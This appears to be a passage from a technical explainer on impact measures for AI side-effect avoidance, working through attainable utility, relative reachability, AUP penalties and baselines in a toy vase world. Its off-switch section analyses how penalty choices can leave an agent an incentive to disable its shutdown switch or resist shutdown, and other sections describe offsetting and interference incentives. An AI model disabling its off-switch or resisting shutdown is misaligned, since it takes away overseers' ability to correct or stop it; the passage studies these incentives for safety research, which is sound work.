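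Dividing the loss by the attainable value removes the effect of multiplication, but not of addition. For the reward of 1 per step with a whole vase, breaking the vase immediately lowers the return from 10 to 1, a loss of 90%. If the designer adds 10 to the reward of every state, the same figures become 110 and 101, and the loss shrinks to about 8%. Turner's remedy is to divide by the whole range between the best and the worst policy:

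$$\frac{V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)}{V^*_R(s) - V^{\min}_R(s)}$$

Here $V^{\min}_R(s)$ is the lowest value any policy gets from $s$. Breaking the vase immediately is the worst policy for this reward, so it scores 1 on either scale, and the best policy scores 0. If the best and worst policies are equally good, Turner sets the ratio to 0.

This normalisation puts all rewards on the same range, but it doesn't establish that they matter equally. A reward for keeping a rug clean and a reward for keeping a worker uninjured both run from 0 to 1, but few people would accept losing all of the second to avoid losing all of the first. Impact measures that combine many rewards need some such normalisation, and whoever chooses it also decides how to trade the rewards off against one another.

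### Recovering the environment from its values

One can reconstruct the room from the five columns of values for the vase world, so the columns determine the attainable value of every reward on the states. This includes rewards that are nonzero in several states, even though attainable values are not additive.

The column for Right contains 8.1, 9, 10, 0 and 0. The highest value outside Right is 9, in Detour, so Detour must be one step away. The ratio of 9 to 10 gives the discount rate, 0.9. Any other state whose value is 0.9 times that of the rewarded state must also have a direct step to it. In the column for Right-broken, these are Left and Left-broken. Checking all five columns this way reveals every move from one state to another. The value of 10 in each rewarded state shows that the robot can also stay there. If it had to leave and come back every other step, the value would be $1/(1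 - 0.81)$, or about 5.26.

Turner proves that this always works if the environment is finite and deterministic. The transition function, the visit counts, and the attainable values of all rewards then carry the same information. Following every policy gives the visit counts, multiplying the counts by the rewards and taking the largest total gives the attainable values, and the steps just described recover the transitions from those values. The value functions for the state-indicator rewards, one per state, are enough for this. Turner's 2019 paper omits the proofs, which are in an appendix to the dissertation. The paper notes that earlier researchers, including Schaul and colleagues in 2015, had observed that value functions seem to contain important information about the environment.

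The reconstruction recovers everything about the room except the names of its states and actions and any duplicate actions. In Right, for example, two of the robot's three actions have the same result, and we can't tell which two from the attainable values. This hardly matters for side effects, since duplicate actions don't change what the robot can do.

The theorem also requires that each value function come with the reward that produced it, because the values alone may not show which state leads to which. Turner gives an example with three states and $\gamma = 0.5$, in which the attainable values are 1.5, 1 and 1.4. The first state might have reward 1 and lead to the second, since $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, or it might have reward 0.8 and lead to the third, since $0.8 + 0.5 \times 1.4 = 1.5$.

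Determinism is the most restrictive assumption. Suppose the robot in Left had a fourth action that took it to Detour or Right-broken with equal probability. For any reward, the Q-value of this action would be the average of the Q-values for going to Detour and for breaking the vase. An average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers, so the new action would never raise the attainable value of any state. The room would therefore have the same attainable values with or without it. Turner uses an example of this kind to show that the theorem fails when outcomes are random. Visit counts known for every discount rate still determine the transitions when outcomes are random, because at a very low discount rate almost all the weight after the first step falls on the states that come next. Turner conjectures that the counts at a single discount rate are also enough in this case, but he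 proves this only for deterministic environments.

The equivalence supports describing an environment by what an agent can achieve in it, as impact measures do, instead of by its physical layout. But it depends on including a reward for every state. A designer who cares only about whole vases might keep only the first three columns. The rows for Right-broken and Left-broken would then both be 0, 0, 0, and wouldn't show whether the robot can still move between the doors after the vase has broken. Even the full set of columns doesn't show which rewards matter, since it includes the reward for keeping the vase in pieces just as it includes the reward for standing in Left.

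A full table of values isn't a compact description. The vase world's table has 25 values, while its transition function has only 15 entries, one for each state-action pair. For the room with ten vases and 20,480 states, the table would have about 419 million values.

### Computing many values together

The direct way to fill in such a table is to solve the Bellman equation once for each reward. Much of this work is repetitive, because the room is the same for every reward. Several methods do part of the calculation before the reward is specified.

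The simplest is the successor representation, a table of discounted visits for one fixed policy. Let $T^{\pi}$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows policy $\pi$, with a row for each starting state. The visits are then

$$M^{\pi} = I + \gamma T^{\pi} + \gamma^2 (T^{\pi})^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which counts the visit to the starting state. Multiplying this table by any list of rewards gives the value of the policy from every state. If the designer changes the reward, the robot can work out what the policy is now worth with one multiplication, without planning again.

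The limitation is that the policy stays fixed. For the reward given in Right-broken, a policy that takes the detour to Right and stays there has value 0 from Left, although the attainable value is 9. A measure based on this policy would badly underestimate what the robot can do.

One can instead keep successor representations for several policies and take the highest value for each new reward. In the vase world, five policies, one for each state the robot might go to and stay in, are enough to get every attainable value exactly. Larger rooms need more policies because the robot may have several routes to the same place, and some rewards depend on the route. Turner shows that one state can have more useful options than there are states in the environment, even when there are only three states, each with four useful options.

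When there are too many states to list, one can count features of the states instead. The totals, called successor features, are the same as Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. A feature for whether the vase is whole would let the designer later change how much the vase matters without recalculating the totals.

Universal value functions, by contrast, estimate attainable values directly. An ordinary value function takes a state as input, and a universal one also takes a description of the goal. The table of attainable values for the vase world is a small example, with five states and five goals. In a large environment, a neural network learns from some combinations of state and goal and estimates the values for the rest. This can save a lot of computation if similar goals have similar values, but there is no general guarantee that the network's estimate for an unfamiliar goal is accurate.

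Forward-backward representations aim to cover every reward function, including those that nobody specified during training. The method learns two functions. The backward function $B(x)$ gives each state a short list of numbers as a code. A reward function then gets a code of its own, which is the sum of the state codes weighted by the rewards:

$$z_R = \sum_x R(x)\,B(x)$$

The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ gives another list of the same length for each state, action and reward code. For each code $z$, the agent follows the policy that chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. Training adjusts $F$ and $B$ until $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(x)$ matches the discounted number of visits to $x$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows that policy afterwards.

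If the match is exact, the method solves the planning problem for every reward. Multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding them up gives

$$\sum_x \bigl(F(s,a,z_R) \cdot B(x)\bigr) R(x) = F(s,a,z_R) \cdot z_R$$

so the product that the agent maximises is the true value of each action under its own policy. A policy that always picks the best action according to its own true values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, and is therefore optimal. The product then equals $Q^*_R(s,a)$.

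An exact match is always possible if each code has as many numbers as there are states. In the vase world, each of the five states could have a code of five numbers, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. A reward function's code would then be its list of rewards, and the forward function would have to contain the visit counts of an optimal policy for every such list. The savings come from using shorter codes, which lose information. With four numbers instead of five, some different reward functions must share a code.

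The encoding may lose information that an impact measure needs. Suppose Right and Right-broken have the same code, perhaps because the robot's camera produces nearly the same image in both. The reward for being in Right and the reward for being in Right-broken then also share a code, so the robot follows the same policy for both. If that policy takes the robot through the vase, the robot gets 0 instead of 8.1 when the designer wants the vase whole. The method would also estimate that breaking the vase had not changed the robot's ability to earn that reward.

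Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli avoid this problem because their gridworlds are small enough that the values for the auxiliary rewards can be computed exactly. They point out that SafeLife, a larger test environment for side effects, is far too big for the same solvers, and that impact penalties use learned Q-functions in practice. Errors in learned values matter most when the true change is small. Moving from Left to Right-broken raises the attainable value of the Right-broken reward from 9 to 10, and an estimation error of 1 could hide that gain. The same error would still leave most of the Right reward's fall from 8.1 to 0 visible, provided that the learned values differ between a whole vase and a broken one.

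## Impact as change in attainable value

When the robot breaks the vase, the robot's attainable value falls sharply for three of the five state-indicator rewards and rises slightly for the other two. An impact measure combines these changes into one number, which a designer can subtract from a task reward. The two best-known measures of this kind, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), compare the values for each reward separately and average the differences. Simpler measures use no candidate rewards, but they can give the same score to harms of very different sizes or kinds.

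Naiff and Goel separate the problem of how to measure a difference from the problem of what to compare the agent's action with. The simplest comparison in the vase world is with staying put for one step, so that is the no-op here.

### Measuring impact without candidate rewards

A designer could describe each state by a list of features, such as the positions of objects in the room, and penalise the distance between the actual features and those in the comparison state. But this distance doesn't depend on whether anyone can undo the change. Pushing a box one square across open floor and pushing it one square into a corner both change its coordinates by 1, although the robot can never get the box out of the corner. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli raise this objection to state-change penalties in general. The penalty also depends on which features and distance measure the designer chooses. Amodei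 and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on these choices.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to get around this by using a huge number of features. They suggest millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their measures is

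$$\max_w \bigl|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\bigr|$$

where $V_w$ is the list of values that the variables take in world $w$, $X$ means that the AI was switched on, and $\neg X$ means that it wasn't. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of the variables, so the measure might work as an alarm. It is less useful for grading ordinary damage. Suppose the variables record the vases in a room but not the robot's position, and every outcome is certain. Taking the detour then scores 0 and breaking one vase scores 1. But breaking a hundred vases also scores 1, because two probabilities can't differ by more than that.

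Measuring amounts instead of probabilities would distinguish one vase from a hundred, but it wouldn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

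Another approach is to measure how hard it would be to get back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount rate for reachability, which may be as high as 1. The unreachability of a baseline state is 1 minus its reachability from the current state. With Left as the baseline and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the unreachability is 0.1 in Detour, 0.19 in Right and 1 in both broken states.

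Since the maximum penalty is 1, a robot that breaks one vase gets the same penalty as one that breaks a hundred. If the baseline is still the starting state, a robot that has already broken one vase can break the other ninety-nine without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found the same flaw in the gridworld with the box. Even on the safer route, the robot can't restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the robot takes the shorter, harmful one.

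Empowerment measures an agent's control over what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting state, or roughly how many bits the agent could send to someone who sees only that state. If actions have deterministic outcomes, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. With four steps, the robot in the vase world has $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of empowerment while the vase is whole and 1 bit after it breaks.

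Amodei and colleagues consider penalising empowerment, so that an agent avoids positions from which it could easily do damage. In the vase world, this penalty would encourage the robot to break the vase, because doing so reduces its empowerment by 1.32 bits. They warn of this incentive to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. They also note that a button cutting the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not.

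Penalising a fall in empowerment instead would also protect the vase in this example, but Krakovna and colleagues show that this penalty fails when the agent loses access to one state and gains access to another. If the agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt, the agent's empowerment can stay the same. In the vase world, suppose the robot could arrange the broken pieces into any of three mosaics, each within four steps. It could then reach five states after breaking the vase, as many as before, so the penalty would be 0. An impact measure therefore has to depend on which states the agent can reach, not only on how many.

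### The value-difference family

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose checking whether switching on the AI significantly changes the expected value of any of a large set of utility functions. This keeps the goals separate, but it compares what is expected to happen rather than what the agent could still achieve. If the robot takes the detour and stays in Right, it collects only 1 from the reward for Left, instead of the 10 it would have collected by staying in Left. That comparison gives a loss of 9, even though the robot can still go back and its attainable value for that reward is 8.1.

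Krakovna and colleagues compare what the agent could achieve from the current state $s_t$ and from the baseline state $s'_t$. They call their general form a value-difference measure:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\bigl(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\bigr)$$

Each $x$ is a source of value, which may be a state to reach or a reward function to optimise. $V_x(s)$ is how much of that value the agent can get from state $s$, so the difference is positive when the agent has lost attainable value. The function $f$ determines how losses and gains count, and $w_x$ is the weight of source $x$.

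Relative reachability uses every state as a source of value, gives them all the weight $1/|S|$ and ignores gains:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\bigl(\text{Reach}(s'_t;x) - \text{Reach}(s_t;x),\, 0\bigr)$$

With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the robot's reachabilities for the five states are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.9 and 0.81 from Left, and 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.9 from Right-broken. The first three fall by 2.71 in total, so the relative reachability penalty for Right-broken is $2.71/5 = 0.542$. The penalty for Detour is 0.054. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, so that delay doesn't matter, the penalty is 0.6 for Right-broken and 0 for Detour.

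Unlike unreachability, this measure increases with the number of broken vases, but not in proportion. Suppose a room has $n$ vases, and the robot can get to all of them but can't mend any. With $\gamma_r = 1$, after breaking $k$ vases it can reach only $2^{n-k}$ of the $2^n$ combinations of whole and broken vases. The penalty is therefore $1 - 2^{-k}$, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, and breaking another ninety adds less than 0.001.

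The attainable utility measure replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, the auxiliary set, and counts gains as well as losses:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} \bigl|V^*_{R_i}(s'_t) - V^*_{R_i}(s_t)\bigr|$$

This allows the designer of the room with a hundred vases to use a hundred auxiliary rewards, each given for keeping one vase whole. The penalty would then be proportional to the number of vases broken. Using auxiliary rewards can also take less computation than relative reachability, which compares all pairs of states, about 419 million in the earlier room with ten vases and 20,480 states. With 30 auxiliary rewards, as in the first AUP experiments, the same room has 614,400 attainable values.

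Attainable utility generalises relative reachability when there is one state-indicator reward for each state and $f$ ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues add a third condition, that the agent cannot reach the rewarded state again later in the same episode, because reachability counts only the first arrival, while a state-indicator reward normally gives reward for every step spent in the state. In the vase world, the robot can stay in any state forever, so every attainable value is exactly 10 times the corresponding reachability, and the two measures differ only by that constant factor. If the robot had to leave Right after each step and come back, the attainable value for Right would be at most 5.26 instead of 10, and the attainable utility measure would give that state only about half as much weight as the others.

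Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli reproduce relative reachability by capping the Q-values of state-indicator rewards at 1. Applying the cap at every step of the calculation gives the rewarded state a value of 1 and a state $d$ steps away a value of $\gamma^d$, as in reachability. Capping only the final values would not work, because different values such as 9 and 8.1 would both become 1.

### The AUP reward and its normalisation

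AUP applies attainable utility to actions. In state $s$, it compares action $a$ with the no-op, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} \bigl|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

This penalty needs no task reward. A designer can calculate it for every action from the rewardless MDP, the no-op and the auxiliary set, before deciding what job the robot will do. On its own, however, it gives the robot no reason to do anything, since staying put always costs 0. The full objective therefore adds a task reward $R$:

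$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

The coefficient $\lambda \geq 0$ determines how much the penalty counts. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. It also converts the penalty into the units of the task reward, so if the designer multiplies the task reward by 60, $\lambda$ has to be 60 times as large to produce the same behaviour.

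SCALE is there because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. The first AUP paper offers two choices. One is the agent's total ability to earn the auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, which requires positive auxiliary rewards:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{R_i \in \mathcal{R}} Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The other is the penalty for some mild action. The later papers, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli and by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, divide by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, which turns the penalty into an average:

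$$\text{SCALE}(s) = |\mathcal{R}|$$

The three versions respond differently to changes in the auxiliary set:

| Normalisation | Double every auxiliary reward | Add 1 to every auxiliary reward in every state | Include every auxiliary reward twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total ability | No change | Smaller penalty | No change |
| Divide by the penalty for a mild action | No change | No change | No change |
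| Divide by the number of rewards | Double the penalty | No change | No change |

Adding a constant to a reward changes the total ability but not the penalty. For the robot in Left, with the five state-indicator rewards, the penalty for breaking the vase is 26.1 and the total ability is 40.78, a ratio of 0.64. Adding 1 to every reward raises the total ability to 90.78 and lowers the ratio to 0.29, although the robot's options are the same.

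None of these normalisations puts the auxiliary rewards on the same scale. Suppose a designer sets the reward for Left-broken at 60 per step, while the other four remain at 1. About two thirds of the penalty for breaking the vase then comes from the gain in that reward. The designer has to correct this separately, for example by drawing all the auxiliary rewards from the same range, as the gridworld experiments do.

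### The penalty in the vase world

With the five state-indicator rewards as the auxiliary set and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-values change as follows compared with staying put:

| Auxiliary reward pays in | Left to Right-broken | Left to Detour | Detour to Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −9 | −0.9 | −0.81 |
| Detour | −8.1 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Right | −7.29 | +0.81 | +0.9 |
| Right-broken | +0.9 | −0.81 | −0.73 |
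| Left-broken | +0.81 | −0.73 | −0.66 |
| **Average absolute change** | **5.22** | **0.83** | **0.80** |
| **Average, decreases only** | **4.88** | **0.49** | **0.62** |

The decreases-only averages for the two moves from Left are exactly 9 times the relative reachability penalties. The factor is 9 rather than 10 because Q-values discount the next state by one more step.

Now suppose the robot has a task reward of 1 per step at the right door, whether or not the vase is whole. If it breaks the vase and stays at the right door, it collects 9 and pays the penalty once. If it takes the detour, it collects 8.1 and pays a penalty for each of two moves, the second discounted by 0.9. With the average form of AUP, the returns are

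$$\text{break the vase: } 9 - 5.22\lambda \qquad \text{detour: } 8.1 - 1.55\lambda \qquad \text{stay: } 0$$

Breaking the vase is best if $\lambda$ is below about 0.245, the detour is best from there up to about 5.23, and standing still is best above that. The robot takes the detour for some values of $\lambda$ only because the detour earns more task reward per unit of penalty than breaking the vase does.

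AUP can also allow an irreversible action that the task requires. Without Detour and Right, the robot in the vase world can reach the right door only by breaking something. With the three remaining state-indicator rewards, the average penalty for this move is 3.57, and the robot makes it as long as $\lambda$ is below $9/3.57 \approx 2.52$. Any $\lambda$ between 0.245 and 2.52 would therefore save the vase in the original world and still allow the necessary breakage in this one.

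The suitable range of $\lambda$ depends on the normalisation. Dividing by the total ability moves it to between about 2.0 and 42.3. The first AUP experiments used this normalisation with a default $\lambda$ of 0.67, at which the robot in the vase world would break the vase. With the average form, the robot takes the detour at the same $\lambda$. In the gridworlds where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, the episode ends at the goal and all auxiliary values drop to 0. The penalty then equals the total ability, so finishing earns $1 - \lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes.

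In practice, a designer wouldn't know the suitable range in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that lowering it in fixed steps may skip the suitable range. In the vase world, a designer who tried 12, then 6, then 0 would see the robot stand still twice and then break the vase. Smaller steps would avoid this here, but the suitable range may be much narrower in other environments. In a real room, the designer might discover that $\lambda$ was too low only after the robot had broken something.

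### Small reversible changes

The discount rate determines how much more the robot pays for breaking the vase than for an ordinary step:

| Discount rate | Average penalty for breaking the vase | Average penalty for stepping to Detour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.22 | 0.83 | 6.3 |
| 0.99 | 59.2 | 0.98 | 60 |

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a general bound that explains the difference. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can certainly get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$. If $k$ is the larger of the two numbers, then for every such reward

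$$\bigl|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\bigr| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

From $s$, the agent can go to $s'$ and then act optimally from there. At worst, it earns nothing on the way and gets the value of $s'$ after a delay of $k_1$ steps. The same argument applies from $s'$ to $s$. The values of two neighbouring states therefore differ by at most 1 at any discount rate. If the agent can't get back, the difference can be almost $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

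But small penalties add up. A robot that paces between Left and Detour forever incurs a penalty of 0.83 at every step, for a discounted total of 8.3. This is more than the 5.22 penalty for breaking the vase and then standing still, even though pacing does no lasting damage. With this no-op comparison, AUP penalizes each change as it happens, so the total also depends on how much the robot moves.

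### Whether gains should count

Relative reachability penalises only decreases, while AUP penalises increases too. The choice hardly affects the robot's behaviour in the vase world. If only decreases count, the robot takes the detour when $\lambda$ is between about 0.235 and 7.75, compared with 0.245 and 5.23 for absolute change. The penalty for breaking the vase is nearly the same either way, since the gains from breaking it are small. The main difference is a smaller penalty for the detour, because the robot is no longer penalised for getting closer to Detour and Right.

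Penalising increases in attainable value seems odd if the purpose is to prevent harm. The main argument for it is that an agent gains attainable value by avoiding being switched off, and a measure that counts only decreases would not discourage this. But penalising increases also discourages improvements. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising all changes can hinder desirable changes more than penalising only decreases does, and Lindner and colleagues give the example of an improvement made by an AI that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide while doing its job.

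The penalty can be large even in the vase world. Suppose the robot is at the right door with the broken vase and some glue that will dry after this step. If it mends the vase now, it moves to the state Right, and if it waits, the vase stays broken forever. Treating the current state as Right-broken, mending raises the Q-values for the three whole-vase rewards by a total of 24.39 and lowers those for the other two by a total of 4.63. The average absolute change is 5.80, so the robot would be penalized more for mending the vase than for breaking it. If only decreases count, the penalty is 0.93 for mending and 4.88 for breaking.

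*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also compares the agent's action with doing nothing at each step, but penalises only negative effects. A designer who doesn't expect the agent to interfere with its own shutdown has good reason to do the same. If shutdown is a concern, penalising increases in attainable value as well offers some protection, but the designer then has to give the agent enough task reward for any repairs or improvements it should make.

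## The baseline: impact compared with what

The vase world penalties so far compared each move with staying put for one step. A rewardless MDP doesn't come with a no-op, so the designer chose that comparison, just as they chose the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna and colleagues assume a no-op that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

The designer also has to decide how far back the comparison goes. They could compare the room with how it was when the robot arrived, with how it would be if the robot had never acted, or with how it would be if the robot had skipped only its last action.

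### Three baselines

Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, and let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ if the agent takes the no-op.

| Baseline | Comparison state at step $t$ | Usual name in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | Starting-state baseline |
| Never acted | $I^t(s_0)$, which applies the no-op $t$ times from the start | Inaction baseline |
| Skipped the last action | $I(s_{t-1})$ | Stepwise inaction baseline |

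Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli interpret each baseline as an assumption about what makes the environment suitable for the correct reward. Using the starting-state baseline means assuming that the room was already in good order when the robot arrived. Using the never-acted baseline means assuming that the processes then under way would keep it in good order. The stepwise baseline allows for people and other processes that keep rearranging the room in response to the robot's actions.

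In the vase world, only the robot moves, so if it starts in Left, the starting-state and never-acted baselines are both Left at every step. With the five state-indicator rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, the average absolute difference in attainable value from Left is 0.92 in Detour, 1.41 in Right and 5.8 in either broken state. This penalty applies on every step the robot spends away from Left, whereas the stepwise baseline penalises each move once. The total penalty is 58 for breaking the vase and staying at the right door, and 13.6 for taking the detour and staying there. If the task reward is 1 per step at the right door, the robot takes the detour when $\lambda$ is between about 0.02 and 0.6. The range under the stepwise baseline was 0.245 to 5.23, so a designer would need a different $\lambda$ but could get the same behaviour. The choice of baseline matters more when the environment also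 changes without the robot.

### Interfering with someone's meal

Krakovna and colleagues test this with a gridworld that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. After each action the agent takes, the belt moves a dish one square to the right, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

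The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent when the person eats the sushi, because the agent can then no longer reach any state that contains the dish. If half of all states contain it, the relative reachability penalty without discounting is at least 0.5 on every later step. Taking the dish off the belt avoids this penalty without reducing the task reward, so even a very small $\lambda$ gives the agent a reason to do it.

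Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define such an interference incentive exactly. They set the task reward to zero, so that only the auxiliary reward or penalty remains, and choose a baseline policy $\pi'$ that represents the default course of action. An interference incentive exists if some other policy $\pi$ earns more from the initial state:

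$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

Here $W$ is the expected discounted total of what remains. In the restaurant, doing nothing earns −0.5 or less on every step after the meal, and saving the dish avoids that loss, so the condition holds.

The same problem arises if the designer uses no baseline and simply pays the agent for remaining able to do future tasks. The 2020 paper shows this with two states. Suppose $x_0$ is the state with the dish on the belt and $x_1$ the state after the meal. The first turns into the second unless the agent intervenes, and there is no way back. The future task will be to reach $x_0$ with probability $F_0$ and $x_1$ with probability $F_1$. In $x_0$, the agent's expected value for the future task is $F_0 + \gamma F_1$, because it can stay there or let the meal happen one step later. In $x_1$ it is only $F_1$. The agent therefore interferes if

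$$F_0 > (1-\gamma)F_1$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, it leaves the person alone only if the state after the meal has at least ten times the weight of the state before it.

Under the never-acted baseline, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. The stepwise baseline has the same effect because its penalty for doing nothing is always 0. However, neither baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent a bad default outcome. For example, the agent receives no penalty for letting a fire spread if it would have spread anyway. A designer who wants the agent to put out fires has to include that in the task reward.

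### Putting the rescued vase back

The never-acted baseline fails in a second environment with a conveyor belt, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the baseline, the agent never acts, so the vase breaks. After the rescue, the actual room differs from the baseline on every remaining step, and the agent is penalized each time. If it puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, the penalties stop and it keeps the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

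Offsetting can also be harmless. Suppose the robot in the vase world gets a single reward for reaching Right by the detour. Its penalties relative to Left then total 13.6 if it stays there and 2.9 if it goes straight back to the left door, so it has a reason to go back. On the conveyor belt, however, the same kind of calculation gives the agent a reason to break the vase it has just saved.

The deviation measure can remove this incentive to offset. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only decreases and ignores delay gives it a penalty of 0, which leaves the agent nothing to offset. The incentive can return if the measure also counts gains or delays.

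The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only at the step when the agent makes it. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it where it is, so the penalty is 0. Putting it back would be a new change with its own penalty.

### Effects that arrive later

Comparing single steps can miss damage that takes several steps to happen. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which a vase is whole, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The robot puts the vase on a belt, where it will break two steps later unless the robot takes it off. The attainable value immediately afterwards is still 10, because the robot can rescue the vase, so putting it there incurs no penalty. The robot then does nothing for two steps, which also incurs no penalty, and the vase breaks. The total penalty is 0 because the attainable value was calculated as if the robot would rescue the vase.

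If the robot drops the vase from a tall building and can't catch it, the attainable value falls before the vase hits the ground. Attainable values therefore already include delayed damage that the robot can't prevent, though they miss damage that it could prevent but doesn't.

An inaction rollout corrects this by predicting what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. It starts once from the state after the agent's action and once from the stepwise baseline state. For the vase on the belt, the first rollout ends with a broken vase and an attainable value of 0, and the second with a whole vase and a value of 10. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later steps:

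$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\bigl(I^k(s)\bigr)$$

This version is for deterministic environments. With the vase on the belt, the attainable values along the rollout are 10, 10, and then 0 at every later step, so the average is $0.1 \times (10 + 9) = 1.9$. If the robot had kept the vase off the belt, the average would be 10, so the penalty for putting it there is 8.1.

A rollout needs a model of what happens when the agent stops acting, and stopping halfway through a plan can be misleading. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but, in the rollout, can't prepare to land. They suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy instead. Naiff and Goel consider letting the agent choose a whole policy for a fixed number of steps. This amounts to using the never-acted baseline within that period, so the agent can again gain by offsetting,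 and effects after it are not penalised.

### The off-switch

The most important delayed effect in this literature is shutdown. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will enter a terminal shutdown state unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward pays 1 on every step on which the agent is still on. If it disables the switch on the first step, its attainable value is

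$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second. Turner and colleagues give the value of waiting as $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which makes the penalty for disabling the switch immediately

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 1$$

Even a penalty of 1 seems too high for the reward they define. An agent that waits one step is still on during that step, so it collects the reward of 1 and loses nothing, which makes the penalty 0. With either penalty, the comparison treats waiting as if the agent were going to disable the switch a moment later.

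With an inaction rollout, an agent that waits keeps doing nothing and has been shut off by the end of the rollout, so its attainable value is 0. The penalty for disabling the switch is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$, the default in their experiments.

The rollout deters the agent only if the penalty also counts gains, since disabling the switch raises the attainable value from 0 to 250. A measure that counts only decreases gives

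$$\max(0 - 250,\, 0) = 0$$

Disabling the switch therefore incurs no penalty, and the agent can go on to earn its task reward. The absolute difference is 250 in either direction, so it also deters an agent from switching itself off when the default is to stay on.

The result still depends on the baseline. In a comment on a 2020 forum post about baselines, TurnTrout considers comparing the agent's prospects with those in its current state. The agent is on now and could stay on, so allowing a shutdown would count as a large loss, and the penalty would encourage the agent to resist it.

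### Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld study

Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent on the sushi belt, on the belt with the vase, and on the box level from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent can push the box either into a corner or to the side. They trained it with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each pair of state and action. They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures, which were unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They compared a reachability discount rate of 0.99 with no discounting, and penalizing only decreases with penalizing absolute change. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning didn't converge properly.

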